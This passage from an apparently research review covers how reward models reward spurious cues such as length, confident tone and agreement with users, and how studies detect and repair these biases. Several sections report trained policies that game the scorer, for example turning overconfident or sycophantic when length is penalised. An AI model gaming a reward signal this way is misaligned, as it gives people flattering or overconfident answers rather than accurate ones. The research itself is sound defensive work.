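| Polished style | Replaces "can expect" with "may anticipate" |
| Mirroring the question | Restates the previous accuracy of 68 per cent |
| Broader scope | Mentions other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Claims 80–90 per cent confidence in the estimate |

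Few of these would surprise a reader of earlier work on reward models. The prompt used to produce the explainer's first training examples listed length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and about a fifth of its training pairs came from collections built around known biases. The explainer was well prepared to recognise familiar cues in a new scorer, so the study is only weak evidence that it can find unfamiliar ones. The sample was also small. If the scorer agreed with people on 70 per cent of the pairs, for instance, only 15 pairs would have been left in which to find mechanisms.

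The researchers then tested whether knowing the mechanisms helps repair a scorer. They repeated the discovery process for two other scorers and had GPT-4o add each scorer's mechanisms to rejected answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done with known cues. They fine-tuned each scorer on 528 to 811 of these pairs and an equal number of ordinary ones and, for comparison, a second copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on two tests of bias and on JudgeBench, a test of general ability.

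| Scorer | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None added | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Half targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None added | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Half targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | None added | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
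| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Half targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone accounted for more than half of each scorer's improvement. The targeted pairs added 2 to 5 points on the two bias tests for the older scorers and less than half a point for the Skywork model. In some categories they did worse than ordinary pairs. For example, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on surface-level hacks was 83.3 per cent with targeted pairs and 86.4 per cent with ordinary ones. The mechanisms carried some useful information, but less than a comparison with the original scorers would suggest.

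### Searching the preference data

Developers can also look for cues in the data before they have a scorer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used GPT-4o to read batches of unlabelled examples and write a short true-or-false program to test for each suspected pattern, such as an answer longer than 300 words. A program gives the same result every time, so the researchers could run each one on the whole dataset and count how often the pattern occurred with each label.

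Testing so many patterns produces false alarms. One dataset had 172 distinct patterns and three labels, which makes 516 possible associations. If none were real, about 26 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The researchers therefore applied a stricter threshold and required every association to appear again in data they had set aside.

The last step was to test whether models use the patterns, since an association in the data doesn't show that they do. The researchers removed each pattern from examples without changing the correct label and checked whether the model's prediction shifted. For deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, the search had selected ten patterns, including negation words. The language model BERT relied on nine of them, and the related model RoBERTa on six. Neither model detectably relied on the pattern with the strongest association, but that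 test used only 27 pairs and could have missed a modest effect. For film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 strongly associated patterns tested, such as the presence of "terrible" or "stupid". When the researchers rewrote a negative review without those words, BERT still recognised it as negative.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first part of their method to RewardBench 2, which has separate sections for different skills. The table gives some of the results. An odds ratio of 6.4 means the odds of an answer having the stated label are 6.4 times as high when the pattern is present.

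| Section | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected answers | 6.1 |
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Chosen answers | 161 |
| Maths | An opener offering to help solve the problem step by step | Chosen answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen answers | 2.8 |
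| Ties | Much longer than the question | Rejected answers | 2.0 |

They describe these patterns as known reward-model biases, but the analysis did not use a reward model, so the results describe the benchmark. In the Focus section, long answers tend to be the bad ones, so a scorer that favours length would do worse there, and one that penalises length could do well without judging content. The safety pattern may not be spurious, because refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often what makes the answer good.

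Searching preference data can also miss cues that a reward model acquired before it was trained on that data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares ten reward models and finds that their values differ according to the language model each one started from. Those built on Llama models, for example, consistently favour "agency", one of two broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe values.

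### Who decides that a cue is a fault?

An edit can confirm that a feature changes the score, but someone still has to decide whether it should. Wang and colleagues left much of that decision to a language model, which may share the scorer's faults. If that model were one of the flattery-prone judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the search would discard flattery as a candidate however strongly the scorer rewarded it. *RewardExplainer* also tends to miss faults that the scorer learned from its annotators, because its filter keeps only mechanisms from pairs where the scorer and the human label disagree.

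The opposite error, flagging a good feature as spurious, is also possible. One of the 17 candidates that survived the filters of Wang and colleagues was a recommendation that a conspiracy believer who finds the topic distressing see a mental health professional, which many people would call good advice. Using judges from different companies would help with the quirks of individual judges, but not with preferences that most language models share, so people should make the final decision and have a way to check facts.

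A confirmed fault may also never affect a policy if the cue rarely appears in its answers. For example, language models rarely put three spaces between words. Developers can check how often their own policy produces a cue before deciding how urgently to correct the fault.

### When a search finds nothing

The search by Wang and colleagues found no candidates in 13 of its 20 topics, and none of the 95 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tried on RewardBench 2's section on following precise instructions was significant. Neither result rules out undetected cues. *UNMASK* relies on short programs, which can count words but can't easily recognise flattery or a condescending tone, so it would miss such cues. Looking inside the scorer doesn't yet solve the problem either. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) broke a scorer's internal activity into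 separate features, but doubted that their version of the method could find spurious ones across a large dataset without guidance.

Rare cues are easy to miss. If a cue appears in 1 per cent of answers and the proposing model reads 16 of them, there is an 85 per cent chance that none of them contains it. A cue that appears in every answer is also hard to notice, because there are no answers without it for comparison.

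Developers can measure how much a search misses by planting a cue themselves. Wang and colleagues adjusted a scorer's output to reward an opening word such as "Sure", and did the same for section headers and lists. The proposing model often suggested the planted cue, even when they added a lot of random noise to the scores. It succeeded most often when a substantial share of the answers had the cue and a substantial share did not. They ran only ten trials per condition, and all three cues were easy to describe. A search that finds these reliably could still miss a subtle cue, such as a slight change in tone that matters only in medical answers.

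## Can a scorer be made to ignore spurious features?

If a scorer rewards length because its training data rarely separated length from quality, adding examples in which the two differ should make it reward length less. Repairs therefore also test this explanation. If it is right, a repair should work when it adds information that distinguishes the spurious feature from the causal one, and fail when it only rearranges information already in the preference labels. Researchers have tried changing the training data, constraining the scorer's internal representation, and editing scorers after training.

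### Rewriting answers on one criterion

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, adds contrasting pairs of answers to the training data. For every question in a preference dataset, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists the criteria a good answer should meet, then rewrites existing answers to change one criterion at a time. If it makes a poor answer more accurate, for example, Crome pairs the new version with the original and labels the new version as better. If it makes a good answer less accurate, Crome labels the original as better.

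One question in the dataset asks for two causes of global warming. Rewriting the rejected answer for accuracy added an explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, while rewriting it for conciseness trimmed the wording. Both versions count as better than the original, although one is longer and the other shorter. Pairs like these make length less useful for predicting which answer is preferred, even if nobody has identified length as a problem.

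Crome also adds ties, which it makes by placing two answers under an unrelated question. In the paper's example, two summaries of a seventeenth-century comedy's themes appear under a question about standards for connecting computer equipment. Neither summary answers the question, so neither should score higher, and any gap must come from something other than how well they answer it.

In the two-weight example, ordinary pairs determined only the sum of the weights, $w_c + w_l = 2.20$. Crome's extra pairs would determine each weight separately. Pairing a correct answer with a corrupted version of the same length would determine $w_c$, and labeling a long and a short irrelevant answer as a tie would set $w_l$ to zero.

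If $\Delta$ is the gap between two scores and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ is the Bradley–Terry probability, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The first sum covers the original pairs and the rewritten ones. In the second, a tied pair adds a penalty of 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. The published equation has the opposite sign before the second sum, which would reward gaps between tied answers and is presumably a misprint. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 and kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary scorer was wrong or uncertain.

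Even with the ties, a scorer could learn to recognise irrelevant answers and give them all the same low score, while still rewarding length among relevant ones. Only a test on ordinary questions can show whether it ignores length there too.

### Where Crome gained and where it lost

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, the earlier method for training robust reward models. RRM also builds extra pairs from answers to other questions, but it does not rewrite answers on chosen criteria. They tested each method on ordinary scorers, which rate one answer at a time, and on pairwise models, which read two answers together and pick one. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench for models built on Gemma 2 9B.

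| Category | RRM, scorer | Crome, scorer | RRM, pairwise | Crome, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 69.2 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 73.1 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 94.4 | 95.7 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 83.5 | 85.5 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.3 points comes from the pairwise models. For ordinary scorers the gain is 2 points, almost all of it from safety, and Crome scored below RRM on both chat categories. The gap on Chat-Hard is about four times the variation between Crome's training runs. Crome also scored below RRM on both with a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B.

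On RewardBench 2, Crome beat RRM on factuality (65.3 against 55.8 per cent) and safety (66.7 against 57.3). It did worse on following precise instructions (31.9 against 37.5), maths (61.8 against 66.1) and the Focus section (73.9 against 75.2). It also did slightly worse than ordinary training on instructions and maths.

The gains on reWordBench, the set of edited RewardBench pairs, are similarly uneven. The pairwise Crome model averaged 9.1 points above RRM over 23 kinds of edit, but three edits that add jailbreak prompts account for 5.6 of those points. Much of the average gain may therefore reflect better judgement of harmful requests. On another edit, which appends the wrong program to the right one and vice versa, Crome scored 31.1 points below RRM.

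A more direct test used 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. A scorer with ordinary training got 65.3 per cent of them right, compared with 68.6 per cent for RRM and 83.1 per cent for Crome. This suggests that the effect of training on ties and rewrites carried over to relevant answers. However, some of the short correct answers are probably refusals, so the result may overlap with the safety gain. A scorer that had learned to penalise length would also do well on this test.

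Two further results fit the causal explanation. First, the kind of contrast mattered more than the number of pairs. RRM's RewardBench average stayed at 82.5 per cent with 50 per cent more data, while Crome reached about 86 per cent with only two-thirds of its usual data. Second, on held-out pairs from the original preference data, Crome's scorer was slightly less accurate than one trained in the ordinary way, at 74.0 against 74.6 per cent. A scorer that stops using a shortcut should lose a little accuracy wherever the shortcut still works.

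The ties contributed less than one would expect from the idea behind them. With the rewritten pairs alone, the pairwise model scored 3.5 points above RRM on RewardBench, and adding the ties raised this lead to 5.4. On reWordBench, the ties reduced the lead from 9.2 points to 8.1. They helped most on Chat-Hard, where they moved the model from 7.0 points below RRM to 0.7 above it.

### Can a language model be trusted to choose the criteria?

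Crome uses a language model, Gemini, to decide which attributes are causal and to rewrite the answers, so Gemini in effect sets the labels. If it overvalues a confident tone, the new scorer may learn to do the same. GPT-4 judged part of the evaluation. When Srivastava and colleagues had scorers choose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45.5 per cent of cases and RRM's in 22.0 per cent, with ties in the rest. If GPT-4 and Gemini favour similar features, that could explain part of the margin.

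The researchers address a narrower version of this objection, that Crome merely copies Gemini's verdicts. Gemini scored 85.0 per cent when it judged RewardBench directly, and the pairwise model trained with its rewrites scored 87.9. Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, scored 83.0 per cent, and the model trained with its rewrites scored 85.2. It is plausible that the trained models would outscore the models that wrote their rewrites, because planting an error in an answer is easier than finding someone else's.

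A student model can outperform its teacher and still inherit the teacher's mistaken criteria, though. Tests with known answers provide better evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, answers selected by Crome were correct more often than those selected by RRM or an ordinary model. Replacing the chosen criteria with five surface traits (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice) markedly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, so the choice of criteria does affect performance. Tone and helpfulness have no comparable answer key, so the objection still applies to them.

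### Giving suspect pairs less weight

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original preference pairs but changes how much each one counts. Fixed rules rewrite the chosen answer to neutralise formatting, wordiness or tone. During training, the method measures how much each rewrite shifts the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. If the lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.1, the shift is 0.4 and the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.6. If the rewrite makes the chosen answer lose, the weight falls further, but never below 0.1.

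On the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the right answer has the plainer style, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for a scorer with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on Easy comparisons hardly changed. The smaller scorer rose from below chance to chance, and the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy was still 41 points.

When Liu and colleagues computed the weights just once, before training, accuracy on Hard comparisons fell to 38.5 per cent, below that of ordinary training. A scorer that has not yet learned a shortcut gives little indication of which pairs will encourage that shortcut.

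Reweighting also depends on contrasts already in the dataset. If every correct answer is longer than the incorrect one, lowering the weight of suspect pairs reduces evidence of every kind without adding any short correct answers. Crome can generate those answers, which may explain why it is the more promising approach for cues that rarely appear without quality.

### Constraining the representation

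Instead of adding pairs, developers can penalise a scorer during training if its scores vary with a named cue. Wang and colleagues do this in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. To deal with length, they sort answers into bins by length and compare the distribution of scores in every two bins. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta)\right] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ, in shape as well as in average, and is zero when they are the same.

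This penalty can create a bias where none existed. It would apply to the perfect marker in the earlier example, who scored long answers 0.6 points higher on average only because more of them were correct. The marker could equalise the averages by taking 0.6 points off every long answer, but padding a correct answer would then lower its score by 0.6 points.

Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version of the penalty, which compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. If annotators chose the correct answers, a perfect scorer would give every chosen answer 1 point, whatever its length, and incur no penalty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither version guarantees invariance.

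They report that the method reduced all four biases they studied, including length and sycophancy. Their test for sycophancy used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but is unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response in 80 per cent of cases and the rejected one in the rest. The test can show whether a scorer ignores an opening phrase, but not whether it prefers the truth to agreement with a mistaken user, because the user was always right.

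Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming cues at all. Their method, CausalRM, splits the scorer's internal state into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. Training combines four aims:

- The causal part should predict which answer annotators chose.
- The causal part should carry as little other information as possible.
- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original state.
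- The non-causal part should be useless for predicting the annotators' choice. A second predictor, called an adversary, tries to make that prediction, and training alters the non-causal part until the adversary fails.

The last aim can push information about length into the causal part. Length is a problem because it predicts annotators' choices, and for the same reason the adversary removes information about it from the non-causal part. The reconstruction requirement then encourages keeping that information in the causal part. The limit on extra information may remove length if correctness already predicts the choices better, but if length and correctness always go together in the data, nothing in the training objective favours correctness over length.

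Yang and colleagues nonetheless report more accurate scorers, better policies and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. Their length test used the naive comparison of averages, so the accuracy gain is more convincing than the explanation that the model has isolated the causal features.

Training a scorer to ignore spurious features seems to require some information beyond the preference labels. Lu and colleagues get it from the prompt, through their causal decomposition. Ng and colleagues get it by assuming how hidden factors generate text, and preference labels alone cannot confirm that assumption.

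### Editing a finished scorer

Retraining is expensive, and a developer may have only a scorer trained by somebody else. Fein and colleagues tested whether a simple edit could remove biases from such a scorer. They studied three scorers from the Skywork V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa.

In one test of length bias, a language model solved GSM8K problems many times, and one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem were kept. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased scorer should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

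The edit starts from the scorer's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each answer. The researchers averaged the states for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ in which wordier answers tend to lie. They then removed that component from every state $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

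With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes the component completely. Suppose a scorer deducts half a point for each unit in this direction, and a short correct answer has 1 unit while a long correct answer has 4. If both would score 3 points without the deduction, they score 2.5 and 1.0 with it. A short wrong answer, also with 1 unit, that scores 1.2 would beat the long correct one. After the edit, both correct answers score 3.0 and the wrong one scores 1.7. The table shows the percentage of the time each real scorer chose the correct answer.

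| Scorer | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa had the traditional bias towards longer answers. It could not tell right from wrong when the answers were of similar length, and it reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on long answers because it preferred the longer text. Removing the bias revealed this inability but did not fix it. The four newer scorers penalised length, and the AllenAI scorer did so strongly enough to reduce its accuracy by 25 points. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for wordy answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected.

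The edit closed most of the gap for three of the newer scorers and left accuracy on short answers almost unchanged. For Skywork Llama 8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The long answers came from a single rewrite, so the direction may also include other changes the rewriting model made, such as a more laboured style. *BiasReducer* is designed to avoid this kind of error.

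Removing the direction did not noticeably harm the scorers' performance elsewhere. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, though the researchers would have counted a drop of up to 5 points as "no worse".

### Hedging and agreement

Fein and colleagues applied the same technique to uncertainty, placing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When they hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one plain, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The scorers also gave higher scores to confident wrong answers than to hedged wrong ones. Skywork Llama 8B scored the hedged version of a wrong maths answer higher only 0.7 per cent of the time.

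After the edit, the average loss from hedging a correct answer was close to zero, and the same scorer chose the hedged wrong answer 60.2 per cent of the time. The scorers' remaining preferences also became more sensible. On one set of general knowledge questions, Skywork Llama 8B had favoured the direct version of a correct answer 98.8 per cent of the time when it could identify that answer and 87.2 per cent when it could not. The edit reduced these figures to 74.3 and 23.1 per cent. The scorer evidently had some information about its own reliability, which its strong preference for confidence had masked.

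Agreement with the user was much harder for scorers to ignore. The researchers took questions that a scorer could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is 12." The scorers preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. DeBERTa was the worst, with the AllenAI scorer close behind at 58 per cent.

Removing a direction for agreement often made the scorers less likely to agree with wrong users, but it also made them less likely to accept good corrections. On one collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, while its agreement with users who were right when it had been wrong fell from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. For the AllenAI scorer on maths, the edit made both problems worse, and agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent.

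The causal explanation accounts for this difference. Padding a correct maths solution leaves it correct, so a scorer can safely ignore the padding. Agreeing with a user may or may not improve an answer, depending on whether the user is right, so a scorer that ignores agreement discards useful evidence. Fein and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the internal states of the four newer scorers to tell long answers from short ones almost perfectly. It was much worse at telling agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones, and for DeBERTa it did no better than chance. They found no direction in the internal states that cleanly represented only the harmful kind of agreement.

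They expect similar trouble with preferences for the style of particular language models. All five scorers tended to give higher scores to text more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than of other models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Style is spread through an entire answer and hard to separate from its content, so a single direction is unlikely to capture it.

### Does the repair survive best-of-N?

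A repaired scorer has to choose well among answers that a policy writes. In Fein and colleagues' test with 64 answers to each general question, the edit reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. After an adjustment for length, a judge preferred the edited scorer's choices to the original's for four of the five scorers. The AllenAI scorer's choices got worse, winning 46.2 per cent of comparisons with the original's. The researchers built a new direction for these questions from similar prompts because the one from maths problems was unsuitable.

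With 64 answers to each maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4. None of the newer scorers changed by more than 0.2 points, even though they had penalised length heavily on rewritten answers. The policy's own answers seldom triggered this bias, because the newer scorers' scores for them were already almost uncorrelated with length. A bias that is obvious in counterfactual pairs can therefore make little difference to a particular policy.

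How a developer measures success also matters. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues fits the overall trend between length and score and subtracts it. With the general questions pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but within each question the correlation grew slightly stronger, from 0.10 to 0.12, and often changed sign. The pooled trend may partly reflect questions that need long answers, so subtracting it can wrongly penalise the longer of two answers to the same question, which is the comparison used in best-of-N. On maths problems, the method lowered the AllenAI scorer's accuracy from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

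Crome also kept its advantage when scorers chose the best of several answers, but it only slowed over-optimisation. Every scorer's selections became less safe as the number of answers grew. With Crome, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 32.2 per cent with best-of-2 to 39.4 per cent with best-of-32. With ordinary training, it rose from 32.8 to 42.1 per cent.

### Training a policy can shift the bias elsewhere

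Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy can change how it writes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against Skywork Llama 8B and subtracted a length penalty from the score. The strongest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens. The table compares policies trained with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, averaged over four runs each.

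| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

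Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because when one cue is weakened, the policy can still earn reward through another. It likely happened here because hedging takes extra words and, as the earlier tests showed, this scorer already gives hedged answers lower scores. The experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the wrong answers, since shorter answers might also have left less room for reasoning or recalling facts.

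Cues can be linked in ways a developer would not expect. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people's accounts of personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged each of these people to be at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. Penalizing length could therefore also encourage sycophancy, although measured sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs.

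The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot generally distinguish a successful repair from substitution or over-correction, even when the true reward of every test answer is known. The proof keeps the scorer, the repair and the test set the same and changes only the starting policy. Every test score stays the same, but the trained policy improves in one case and gets worse in another because the starting policies have different tendencies for the repaired scorer to reward.

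Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, in which the policy shifts to exploiting another cue. Twelve were shown to improve the resulting policy, but without tracking a stated set of other biases. They recommend testing a repaired scorer with at least two starting policies, under best-of-N or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness each time. Even then, the policy could shift to a cue nobody is measuring.

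### Over-correction

Some repairs fail because they are too strong. Fein and colleagues varied the strength, $\alpha$, of an edit that removed scorers' preference for statements of high confidence. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured how closely the confidence label a scorer preferred tracked whether the scorer had identified the correct answer. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

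| Scorer | No edit | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full strength worked best for the first scorer but destroyed useful information in the other two. A developer has to choose the strength separately for each scorer, using questions with known answers.

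Changing the strength will not help if the cue carries information the scorer needs, as with agreement. Length can pose the same problem outside maths. Srivastava and colleagues also tested ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate scores for length and quality. A policy trained with ODIN wrote answers about half as long as those of a policy trained with an ordinary scorer. Even after an adjustment for length, its win rate was 41.5 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for the ordinary scorer's policy. The policy trained with Crome won 59.9 per cent with answers only about 4 per cent shorter than those of the ordinary scorer's policy, so making answers shorter was evidently not the same as removing the undue reward for length.

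Changing the training data can over-correct too, as happened with lists when Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their scorers. They might have avoided this by balancing the added pairs, so that the cue appeared in the correct answer in some pairs and in the wrong answer in others.
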